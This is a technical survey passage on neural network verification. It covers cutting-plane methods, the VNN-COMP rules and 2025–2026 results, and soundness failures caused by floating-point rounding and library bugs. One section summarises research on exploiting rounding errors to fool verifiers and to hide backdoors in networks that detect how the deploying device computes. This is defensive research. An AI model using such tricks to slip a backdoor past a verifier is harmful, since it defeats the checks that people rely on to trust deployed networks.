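At each subproblem, Marabou propagates bounds and then uses a SAT solver to check whether the current phases contradict the stored clauses. This check can close the subproblem or fix the phases of more neurons. Elsaleh and colleagues report speedups of up to 1.9 times across three tasks that involve series of related instances.

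The methods compare as follows.

| Constraint | What it excludes | Extra work per subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| cplex cuts in GCP-CROWN | Fractional phases and neuron values, across layers | A product with hundreds or thousands of cuts in every pass |
| BICCOS cuts | Phase combinations already proved, including fractional ones | A product with roughly 90 to 170 cuts, plus bounds to test shorter cuts |
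| Multi-neuron constraints | Impossible joint values of a few neurons | A sparse product, after computing the constraints |
| Conflict clauses | Phase combinations already proved, once all but one phase is fixed | A call to a SAT solver, with no change to the pass |

SDP-CROWN (2025) improves on per-neuron relaxations without adding cuts. It is designed for input regions that are Euclidean balls, where the limit on the total size of the perturbation links all the neurons. If 100 neurons copy the 100 inputs, and the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 around 0, the ReLU outputs sum to at most 10, but the upper lines of the separate triangle relaxations allow 55. With one additional parameter, SDP-CROWN uses semidefinite programming to derive a linear bound for the whole layer that the ordinary backward pass can use.

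### When cuts pay

Cuts are worth using if they reduce the number of subproblems by a larger factor than they slow the bounding passes. For example, if cuts slow the search to a quarter of its speed, they must remove two levels of splits from every branch to break even.

GCP-CROWN easily met this condition on Base. It examined about 630 subproblems per second, 2.8 times slower than β-CROWN's 1,760, but needed only one eightieth as many subproblems. Its 4-second runtime included setup, so the slowdown per subproblem was probably smaller.

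The tradeoff was much closer on the adversarially trained CNN-A-Adv network for CIFAR-10. The default version of BICCOS reduced the average number of subproblems by 84 percent, from 63,810 to 9,903, but the average time fell only from 5.2 to 4.3 seconds. The counts cover only instances that needed a search, while the times cover all verified instances. On the MNIST version, cplex's cuts raised the average time from 3.5 to 7.3 seconds, and GCP-CROWN verified one image fewer than β-CROWN. Zhang and colleagues had earlier measured a gain of three images on the same network, so a difference this small could favor either verifier.

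Part of the overhead is fixed, and on easy instances the cuts don't save enough time to make up for it. The multi-tree search takes 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening cuts takes another 3 to 20 seconds in total on a hard instance with a few hundred rounds. Fetching cuts from CPLEX takes a few seconds even though it runs in parallel. With a limit of several minutes per instance, these delays rarely prevent a proof, but with a short limit the search may run out of time before the cuts have any effect.

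As with splits, a cut's multiplier can grow only a limited amount in 20 gradient steps, reaching about 0.18 in one round with the learning rate that Zhang and colleagues used on oval21. The cut on network B needs a multiplier above 0.5 to prove the property. Multiplying the cut by 10, to get 10·ẑ1 + 10·ẑ2 ≤ 20, would lower that threshold to 0.05, so the scale of a valid cut affects how much it helps.

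## The competition record, 2020 to 2026

VNN-COMP's organizers run every verifier themselves, on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. This avoids relying on developers' own comparisons, which usually either run rival tools on the developer's machine or copy their times from papers that used different hardware. The first competition took place in 2020, though VNN-COMP's website traces its origin to a workshop in 2019.

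### Rules and scoring

Researchers propose benchmarks each spring. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 200 images from one dataset, and the proposer sets the time limit for each instance. The limits in one benchmark may total at most six hours, although Ladner and colleagues list two 2026 benchmarks that exceeded this, at 11.5 and 15 hours. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. If it gets fewer votes but at least one, it enters the extended track, which has its own ranking.

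Each team chooses one of three machines.

| Machine | Processor threads | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |

A team that gives up the GPU gets at least twice as many processor threads. Teams also choose their tools' settings, and in 2025 they had to do so before the final test sets became public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

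A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75 percent likely to be right. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must provide a valid counterexample.

The organizers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and scale the total by the best tool's:

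benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points).

A negative total counts as 0. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so a small benchmark has the same weight as a large one. In 2026 a correct answer added 8.3 points to the final score on cersyve, a set of 12 control problems, and 0.09 on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems.

Until 2024, fast tools also earned a time bonus. Since 2025, speed has not affected the score as long as a tool answers within the time limit. The organizers measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and allow for it in the time limits. In 2026, start-up times ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds.

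### From 2020 to 2025

Total scores from different years are not comparable, because the benchmarks, the penalty and the bonus have all changed. Individual benchmarks give a better idea of progress. Verifiers have been tested on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks since Reluplex in 2017, when checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN's proofs typically took about two seconds.

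On the oval benchmarks of small CIFAR-10 networks, the best tool solved 11 of 30 instances in 2021 and 25 of 30 in 2022. The instances were new each year, so some of the increase may come from easier instances. But GCP-CROWN's cutting planes produced a similar increase on the 2021 set, so better bounds probably explain much of it.

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools, on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The table shows their places in the regular track and the machine each used, with the score and the number of instances solved in 2026. The highest possible score was 2,400, and there were 3,373 instances.

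| Tool | Main method | 2025 | 2026 | Score | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1, GPU | 1, GPU | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, branch and bound | – | 2, GPU | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, input and neuron splits | 3, CPU | 3, GPU | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search over neuron phases | 2, GPU | 4, GPU | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
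| NNV | Star sets | 5, GPU | 5, GPU | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, input and neuron splits | 4, GPU | 6, GPU | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | – | 7, GPU | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes | – | 8, GPU | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | Attack and α-CROWN, no search | – | 9, CPU | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| ACT | Abstract bounds, branch and bound | – | 10, GPU | 650.3 | 1,558 |
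| nnenum | Star sets, LPs | 6, CPU | 11, CPU | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and local optimization | 7, CPU | 12, CPU | 450.8 | 559 |
| Agate | Interval bounds, input splits | – | 13, GPU | 0 | 254 |

NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, although both reports list the same version of its code. Vibecheck was new, and PyRAT had moved from the CPU machine to a GPU. NeuralSAT also gave 94 wrong answers, which reduced its scores on two benchmarks to 0. If those answers had earned no points and no penalty, it would have scored about 1,860 points and finished third.

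### How the first two places were decided

α,β-CROWN solved 93.8 percent of the instances in 2026, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had the top score on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks and on all six extended ones. It lost 38.5 of its 56 missing points on ViT (small vision Transformers) and 17 on SoundnessBench, where it gave its only wrong answer. The remaining 0.6 points came from a single TinyImageNet counterexample that Vibecheck found and α,β-CROWN did not.

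Vibecheck matched α,β-CROWN on 13 benchmarks and solved 56 fewer instances overall. Traffic Signs Recognition, a benchmark of 45 instances, accounted for 39 of the 65 points between them. Its networks restrict most weights to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there, Vibecheck found 22, and no tool proved any property. The gap on this benchmark is mainly a difference in finding counterexamples, and is weak evidence of which tool has the tighter bounds.

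The organizers' results for α,β-CROWN on the larger image networks closely matched the developers' own experiments. The tool proved 127 properties on the competition's version of CIFAR-100 and 139 on its version of TinyImageNet, each within one of the number Zhou and colleagues had reported for the tool with clipping.

### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote it from instructions in ordinary language. Vibecheck combines linear bound propagation, optimized slopes, zonotopes, star sets and a MIP solver with a GPU branch-and-bound search that they call "maybe new".

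The result suggests that the published methods are now understood well enough for a small team to build a tool that nearly matches the leader, which came out of several years of research. It does not show that a team without Bak's experience could do the same, since Bak had already developed the verifier nnenum and is one of the competition's general chairs. The public benchmarks probably helped too, because a programming agent could test each change on thousands of instances, many with known answers from earlier years.

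Vibecheck had no wrong answers in either track. This is encouraging for a program that a language model wrote in two months, but the competition can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample or the proposer knows the right answer.

### PyRAT's zonotopes

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, uses *abstract interpretation*, which passes a whole set of inputs through the network and computes an outer approximation of the result at every layer. It mainly represents these sets as *zonotopes*, which describe every value in the network as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1.

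In network B, f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), the inputs x1 and x2 are the first two symbols, and z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 are exact. For an unstable ReLU, the standard rule encloses the curve between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l), and a new symbol covers the gap. With l = −2 and u = 2, the two outputs are

ẑ1 = z1/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e1,  ẑ2 = z2/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e2,

with e1 and e2 between −1 and 1. The output is then 1.5 − x1 − 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2, and its minimum is −0.5. This is the same bound that CROWN gives. On network A the x1 terms cancel and the zonotope gives 0.5, the exact minimum, because its fixed slope of 1/2 happens to be the best one.

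Zonotope propagation bounds every neuron in one forward pass, so it needs no separate backward passes for the intermediate bounds. But each unstable neuron adds a symbol, so the expressions get longer with depth. The standard rule also chooses each slope before the pass reaches the output, while α-CROWN can adjust the slopes for the output being verified.

Shared symbols also help to compare two networks on the same input. If one network computes x1 + x2 and the other x1 + 0.9·x2, with both inputs between -1 and 1, their difference is 0.1·x2, which is at most 0.1 in size. Separate intervals for the two outputs would allow a difference of 3.9. PyRAT's developers used shared symbols for the new benchmarks that involve several networks or inputs. On one of these, isomorphic-acasxu, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck solved 38.

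PyRAT splits the input region on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger ones, where it can use a GPU. In 2026 it had the top score on five regular benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and gave no wrong answers. It did worse on benchmarks where proofs need a large search over neurons. It proved 88 properties on CIFAR-100 and 75 on TinyImageNet, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127 and 139. It proved none on the controller-stability benchmark lsnc-relu, where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68.

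### Where CPU tools still do well

PyRAT took third place in 2025 running on the machine without a GPU, but the best entry on that machine in 2026 came ninth. The CPU verifier Marabou did not enter in either year. NeuralSAT kept the search techniques of SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to arithmetic, but it runs on a GPU. Some tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, still use MIP solvers internally.

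nnenum, Bak's older tool, shows where the CPU is still enough. It represents sets of values as *star sets*. A star set consists of all points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, transformed by a linear map. Splitting a neuron just adds an inequality, which keeps the set exact, but the tool has to solve LPs to find the set's limits. On 64 processor threads, nnenum solved every instance of two benchmarks, an aircraft-maintenance network (62 instances) and a taxiing controller (60 instances). It also proved all 139 true ACAS Xu properties, as many as α,β-CROWN. ACAS Xu has only five inputs and the taxiing controller has four. The maintenance networks take several hundred inputs, but their robustness properties vary only 2 to 16 of them.

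nnenum's weakness was not always its bounds. On the CORA benchmark, which has fully connected image classifiers, it proved 21 properties, and α,β-CROWN proved 25. But α,β-CROWN also found 127 counterexamples and nnenum found one, so nnenum scored only 14.5 out of 100. A fast attack would have recovered most of the difference without a GPU. SuperSimple ran on the same type of machine and found 126. On larger networks nnenum's bounds were also too slow. It entered the benchmark with VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but solved none of the 18 instances, all of which α,β-CROWN proved.

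Choosing a GPU machine does not guarantee a high place. NNV used one and came fifth, but nearly all of its methods run on the CPU. Agate also had a GPU and came last, because a bug its developer introduced at the last minute corrupted its counterexamples.

### What a tool without a search can solve

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, entered SuperSimple to measure how much of the competition needs advanced methods. It runs only a PGD attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, with no search afterwards, and it competed without a GPU.

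SuperSimple solved 46 percent of the regular instances, about half as many as α,β-CROWN. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples (1,007 against 1,182) but only 27 percent as many proofs (544 against 1,982). The gap varied greatly between benchmarks, as this selection shows.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN |
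|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| CORA | 180 | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 139 | 35 | 38 |

On the malware and CORA benchmarks, a simple tool does nearly as well as the winner. The zeros on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are partly due to the proposers removing the images that plain CROWN could verify. The overall figure of 46 percent depends heavily on safeNLP, which supplied more than half of SuperSimple's solved instances. Excluding safeNLP, SuperSimple solved 32 percent of the instances and α,β-CROWN solved 91 percent.

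Several other benchmarks no longer separate the strongest tools. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved every instance of ten benchmarks, and nine tools solved every instance of the taxiing-controller benchmark. One of the nine, SobolBox, cannot prove that a property holds. It samples inputs, runs an optimizer from the most promising ones, and reports that the property holds if the outputs it found stay within the limits. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". They earned full marks on two benchmarks because the competition rewards correct verdicts without requiring a proof.

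The ViT benchmark raises a similar problem at the top of the table. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, so the other tools' scores on the benchmark were scaled to ACT's. No tool found a counterexample to any instance, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed the images on which their attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks, so its ViT result needs an independent check. If ACT's ViT results did not count, α,β-CROWN's total would rise to about 2,382, and the first four places would stay the same.

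### Who chooses the benchmarks and settings

Competing teams proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. A team knows its own benchmarks well and may prefer problems that suit its tool. On its team's seven benchmarks, α,β-CROWN scored 643.9 points and Vibecheck 646.1, so its lead over Vibecheck came entirely from the other 17. Half of its 530-point lead over PyRAT came from those seven benchmarks, but α,β-CROWN would still have won by a wide margin without them.

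Some choices worked against the winner, α,β-CROWN. Kaulen selected the instances of the certified-training benchmark by how long α,β-CROWN took on them, and included some that it could not solve. The organizers also had little to gain from its victory. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report belonged to teams that entered other tools, and none belonged to the α,β-CROWN team. There is one connection, through Christopher Brix, whom VNN-COMP's website lists as an evaluation chair. He co-wrote the BICCOS paper, whose cuts α,β-CROWN uses.

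The effect of tuning is harder to assess. The α,β-CROWN developers publish a separate version for reproducing the competition results and tell everyone else to use the main version. NNV's developers also adapt their method to each benchmark. The ranking therefore depends on both the tool and its developers' skill in configuring it, and a new user may get worse results on an unfamiliar network. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool runs on all the benchmarks without tuning, so a new user may come closer to matching its 2,637 solved instances than α,β-CROWN's winning 3,164.

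In *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026), Kaulen and Holger Hoos use a program to search for good settings for the winning verifier. Kaulen says he entered SuperSimple, a baseline that non-experts can run, partly because the leading tools are hard to configure.

### What the organizers changed

In 2026 the organizers tightened the checks on counterexamples and introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a new specification format. The old format had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different files. It also could not express properties that involve several networks. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and parsers for several programming languages. Every benchmark in the regular track came in both formats, and the organizers plan to drop the old one in 2027.

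The organizers also published the software that runs the competition, so teams can test their entries on their own servers under the same procedure. This saves money, since running every tool on every benchmark is expensive. The time limits of the regular benchmarks alone total 132 hours per tool.

For future competitions, Ladner and colleagues suggest benchmarks that track progress from year to year, less tuning, and a mode in which tools process instances in batches. A batch mode could favour GPU tools further. In the longer term, they want to require tools to support every claim that a property holds with a proof that a separate program can check.

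## Rounding errors, bugs and wrong verdicts

The soundness proof for β-CROWN, which shows that the method never verifies a false property, assumes exact real arithmetic and a correct implementation. α,β-CROWN computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, which rounds the result of most operations, and its code can contain bugs. Rounding errors or bugs can cause it to verify a false property.

### A bound that rounding lifts above 0

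A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. Above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, the format can represent only even whole numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216.

Network D turns this into a wrong verdict. It has one input x, between 0.25 and 1, and computes

z1 = x + 16,777,216,  z2 = ẑ1 − 16,777,216,  f = ẑ2 − 0.5.

Both neurons are always active, so f(x) = x − 0.5. The minimum is −0.25, so the property f > 0 is false. The backward pass adds up its constant one layer at a time, and in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding loses the 0.5 at the second step.

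| Step | Exact expression | Constant in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the output | ẑ2 − 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Substitute z2 | ẑ1 − 16,777,216.5 | −16,777,216 |
| Substitute z1 | x − 0.5 | 0 |

The computed bound is f(x) ≥ x, with a minimum of 0.25, so the verifier declares the false property proved.

The same network can also violate the property after a correct proof. If x lies between 0.75 and 1, the true minimum is 0.25, and a verifier that computes in 64 bits proves the property correctly. But a device that runs the network in 32 bits rounds z1 to 16,777,216 for every input, gets z2 = 0 and outputs −0.5, while a 64-bit device outputs the right value. The proof covers only the mathematical function, and a device's precision and order of operations can change the output.

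Ordinary networks don't have weights like these. Replacing 16,777,216 with 1 in the example shrinks the rounding error to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Errors add up in a large network. In the worst case, adding 1,000 numbers with an average size of 0.1 in 32-bit arithmetic gives an error of about 0.006, but the individual errors usually cancel and leave a much smaller total.

A rounding error makes the computed bound positive on a subproblem with a counterexample only if the error is larger than the violation and the looseness of the relaxation combined. Accidental false proofs are therefore unlikely while the relaxation is loose. They become more likely deep in the search, where few unstable neurons remain and the bounds are nearly exact. The search may also discard hundreds of thousands of subproblems, and wrongly discarding one is enough for a false proof.

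### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an attacker can find such errors systematically. Given a trained network, they searched for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks whose architecture and weights make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. The first attack matters more for ordinary use because it doesn't require a network designed to deceive the verifier.

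In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues fooled MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a MIP solver. They added a few neurons with weights of very different sizes, much as in network D, and used the resulting error to hide a backdoor, a behaviour triggered by a particular input pattern. Small random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

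Both attacks predate the current GPU verifiers, but later work shows that the weakness remains. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes bounds on a network's exact output from bounds on the output of the deployed network. Its backdoored networks detect how a device computes and change their behaviour accordingly. Network D contains a simple detector of this kind, because z2 equals x in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and later layers could use the difference to change the output. The tests included β-CROWN on a CPU and on a GPU, GCP-CROWN and MN-BaB, and all the verifiers tested were vulnerable. Even verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly failed to bound the output of the deployed networks.

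These results are serious if a network comes from an untrusted supplier, but they are little evidence of how often rounding changes the verdict on a network nobody has tampered with.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) reports unsound results from several leading verifiers on SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark that encodes 100 logical formulas as networks. For a formula that can be satisfied, a counterexample is an input made up only of zeros and ones. Any value in between makes a second output positive, which the specification forbids. Counterexamples therefore lie exactly on the boundary of what the specification allows, and even a tiny error can change the verdict. The error rate on this benchmark probably overstates the risk on image networks, where a violation usually covers a larger set of inputs.

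### SoundnessBench

Bugs are harder to study than rounding, because people can detect a false proof only if they know a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision Transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample. The organizers later traced the result to problems with an external solver.

For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with planted counterexamples. The group includes Huan Zhang, who co-leads the α,β-CROWN team. A planted counterexample is useful only if the verifier's initial attack misses it, because otherwise the tool never computes a bound.

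The data are random points with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, each with a random label from two classes. For each network, the researchers chose 20 points and planted a counterexample near ten of them, close to the edge of the allowed region. They then trained the network with two goals:

- It should give the wrong label at each planted counterexample, but only by a small margin, because a large margin makes the spot easier for an attack to find.
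- It should give the right label at all inputs that an attack has found during the last 300 rounds of training.

Both parts were necessary. No counterexample stayed hidden when the researchers trained against only the latest attack, and at most about one in ten did without the small-margin rule.

Finally, they ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and a 5,000-step PGD attack with 1,000 restarts, and removed every counterexample that either found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined closely, the hidden points lay on average 0.0003 and 0.0007 from inputs with the right label, while the allowed perturbations were 0.5 and 0.2, respectively.

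Each verifier had 100 seconds per instance. A proof for any of the 206 instances is false. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of instances.

| Verifier | False proofs | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, neuron splits | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, input splits | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, neuron splits | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, input splits | 4 | Average pooling |
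| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh, vision Transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, which both used to compute bounds. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which slide a window over an image and output the average of each window. auto_LiRPA assumed that the window moves by its own width at each step, and it returned wrong bounds without a warning when the step differed from the width. Its developers fixed the bug with the help of the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected its connection to Gurobi's solver for quadratic problems, but the cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown.

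This also weakens one of the competition's safeguards. Agreement between two tools is good evidence only if they compute their bounds independently, and these two shared a library.

A score of zero false proofs on SoundnessBench is limited evidence of soundness, because a verifier can score zero by proving nothing. On the tanh and Transformer networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of the ordinary instances, so they were unlikely to produce a false proof there. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not run the Transformers.

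Zhou, Shen and colleagues also measured how large a bug must be before the benchmark reveals it. They modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to shrink the input region and the intermediate bounds towards the values at the unperturbed input. On four convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only after they shrank them by 26 to 50 percent. When they instead made the search discard new subproblems at random, a false proof appeared only once it discarded 38 to 45 percent of them. The researchers count these tests as successes because the benchmark did reveal the bugs. But rounding errors are millions of times smaller, so the benchmark is better suited to finding large programming mistakes than rounding errors.

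### Comparing bounds with sampled runs

A verifier can also test its bounds directly by running sampled inputs from the region through the network. If even one input gives a neuron a value outside its bounds l and u, that proves a bound is wrong. This works even if the property holds, and it points to the layer where the error started. Liu and Sui (2026) developed a check of this kind in *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency*. According to Ladner and colleagues, the ACT verifier, which Sui co-develops, includes it.

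Sampling catches large errors much more easily than small ones. In network B, z1 = x1 + x2 reaches 2 at one corner of the square. If a bug gave an upper bound of u = 1.5, about 3 percent of random inputs would exceed it, and 100 samples would have a 96 percent chance of revealing the bug. If the bug gave u = 1.99, only about one input in 80,000 would exceed it. Image inputs have far more coordinates, so random samples almost never bring a neuron near its extreme values. An attack that pushes a neuron towards its limit would be a better test, but it takes more time.

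ACT still gave ten wrong answers in the 2026 competition. A passed check therefore does not establish that a verifier is sound.

### Wrong answers in 2026

The competition counts "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. These are the counts for the regular track.

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
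| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Bright | 0 | 1,677 to 3,108 |

About 3.4 percent of NeuralSAT's answers were wrong, compared with 0.03 percent for α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN's one error came on SoundnessBench, its own team's benchmark.

The count includes both false proofs, which can lead someone to trust an unsafe network, and false alarms, in which a tool claims a violation without a valid counterexample. Users can detect a false alarm by running the network. Agate's errors were largely false alarms, because its bug corrupted the counterexamples it had found. On the aircraft-maintenance benchmark, it received 17 penalties, the same as the number of instances for which other tools found a counterexample. The totals do not show how many of NeuralSAT's 94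 errors were of each kind.

The count can also be too low, since some false proofs go undetected. Ladner and colleagues say the organizers will explore checking results against known answers where they exist. This would help on SAT ReLU, where the proposer knows all 100 answers in advance.

### What counts as a counterexample

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the specification within a fixed tolerance. An input slightly outside the specified region could therefore count as a counterexample even if no input inside the region violated the property. One verifier could then correctly prove the property while another earned points for a counterexample.

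In 2026 the organizers removed the tolerance on the input. They run each submitted input through the network on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and compare the output with the specification.

| Submitted input | Output in the reference run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Violates the property exactly | Full points, and contradicting proofs receive a penalty |
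| Inside the region | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | Full points, but contradicting proofs receive no penalty |
| Outside the region, even slightly | Any | Not a valid counterexample |

Suppose a violation requires f ≤ 0, and the reference run on a tool's counterexample gives f = 0.00005. The tool keeps its points because the violation may be real, and the tool may have computed a slightly different value of f. But the evidence is too weak to penalize a verifier that reported the property as proved, so both tools can earn full points for opposite answers.

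Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run uses finite precision. In network D, the property holds for x between 0.75 and 1, but a 32-bit reference run would output −0.5 there. The organizers would accept any of these inputs as an exact counterexample and penalize a verifier that had correctly proved the property over the real numbers. Fixing the software version makes such a verdict repeatable, but the verdict still depends on the software.

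### Remedies and their costs

*Directed rounding* protects proofs from the verifier's own rounding errors. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed limits always enclose the exact ones. In network D, −0.5 − 16,777,216 then becomes −16,777,218, the final constant is −2, and the verifier no longer produces the false proof. However, directed rounding also loosens the bounds. For x between 0.75 and 1, the bound is −1.25, and the verifier can no longer prove a property that is true.

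Directed rounding is also difficult to add to the present tools. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in PyTorch, which, according to Tsao and Talbot, gives programs no control over the rounding direction. They also warn that verifiers with directed rounding can lose their guarantee when they hand a problem to a MIP solver, which does its own rounding. Their alternative, JET, runs interval arithmetic with directed rounding on a GPU inside a branching search. Once a box is narrower than 10⁻⁶, JET stops splitting it and labels it unknown. They tested JET only on SAT ReLU, so its speed on image networks is unclear. Interval bounds are also looser than CROWN's.

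A *safety margin* is much simpler. The verifier accepts a bound only if it exceeds a small number, such as 0.0001, instead of 0. This takes no extra computation and should catch most ordinary rounding errors, but it leaves a few true properties unproved. It gives a guarantee only if the margin is larger than the largest possible error, which is 0.5 in network D. Switching to 64 bits reduces rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million. But numbers then take twice the memory, so the GPU holds half as many subproblems, and many GPUs run 64-bit arithmetic far more slowly.

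Another option is to search on the GPU and recheck the result on a CPU, which can control rounding. Linear bound propagation suits this because the recheck can reuse the α and β that the GPU found, so it needs only one pass with controlled rounding per discarded subproblem. Judging by β-CROWN's speed on a single processor core, these passes would take roughly five minutes for an average search on the Base network, not counting the extra time for directed rounding. The recheck must also cover the intermediate bounds, because they come from the same rounded arithmetic.

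Kaulen and colleagues record that PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness without qualification in 2025, when the tool competed without a GPU. After it moved to a GPU in 2026, the developers limited the claim to the CPU, so its GPU results do not have the same guarantee.

None of these measures covers the deployed network, which has rounding errors of its own. One way to cover it is to verify the floating-point program that the device runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven general software verifiers on 912 such programs, with 900 seconds for each. ESBMC settled 162, the most of any tool that gave no wrong answers. Across all tools, most runs ended without a verdict, and 3 percent ended in a wrong one, which was 22 percent of the verdicts given. At present this approach is slower and less reliable than the verifiers it would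 replace.

*Checkable proofs* would catch bugs as well as rounding errors. For a branch-and-bound search, a proof could consist of the tree of splits and the multipliers for every discarded subproblem. A small separate program could then confirm each bound in exact arithmetic, and users would need to trust only that program. However, the proof grows with the number of subproblems and can be very large, and exact arithmetic is slow. Some verifiers already produce proofs, but Zhou, Shen and colleagues point out that each existing method works only with the verifier it was built for.

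## Network size, timeouts and the range of problems that can be verified

On the regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and left 208 of the 3,373 instances unsettled. The ViT benchmark, whose two networks each have at most 76,000 parameters, accounted for 77 of the unsettled instances, while VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, accounted for none. The table uses Ladner and colleagues' published figures.

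| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit (s) | Instances | Unsettled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1,200 | 18 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 | 200 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| CORA | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 30 | 180 | 28 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 | 200 | 77 |
| lsnc-relu | 275 | 27 | 80 | 0 |

The comparison is not controlled, because the time limit for VGG-16 instances was twelve times that for ViT instances, and the proposers of the ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed images that plain CROWN could verify. Even so, parameter count predicts very little about whether a network can be verified. The lsnc-relu network is tiny, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties.

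### Unstable neurons and loose bounds

Difficulty depends mainly on how many neurons are unstable over the input region and how loose their bounds are. Some VGG-16 properties let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary. If one pixel changes slightly, nearly every neuron is stable, so a verifier may need few splits or none, even in a large network.

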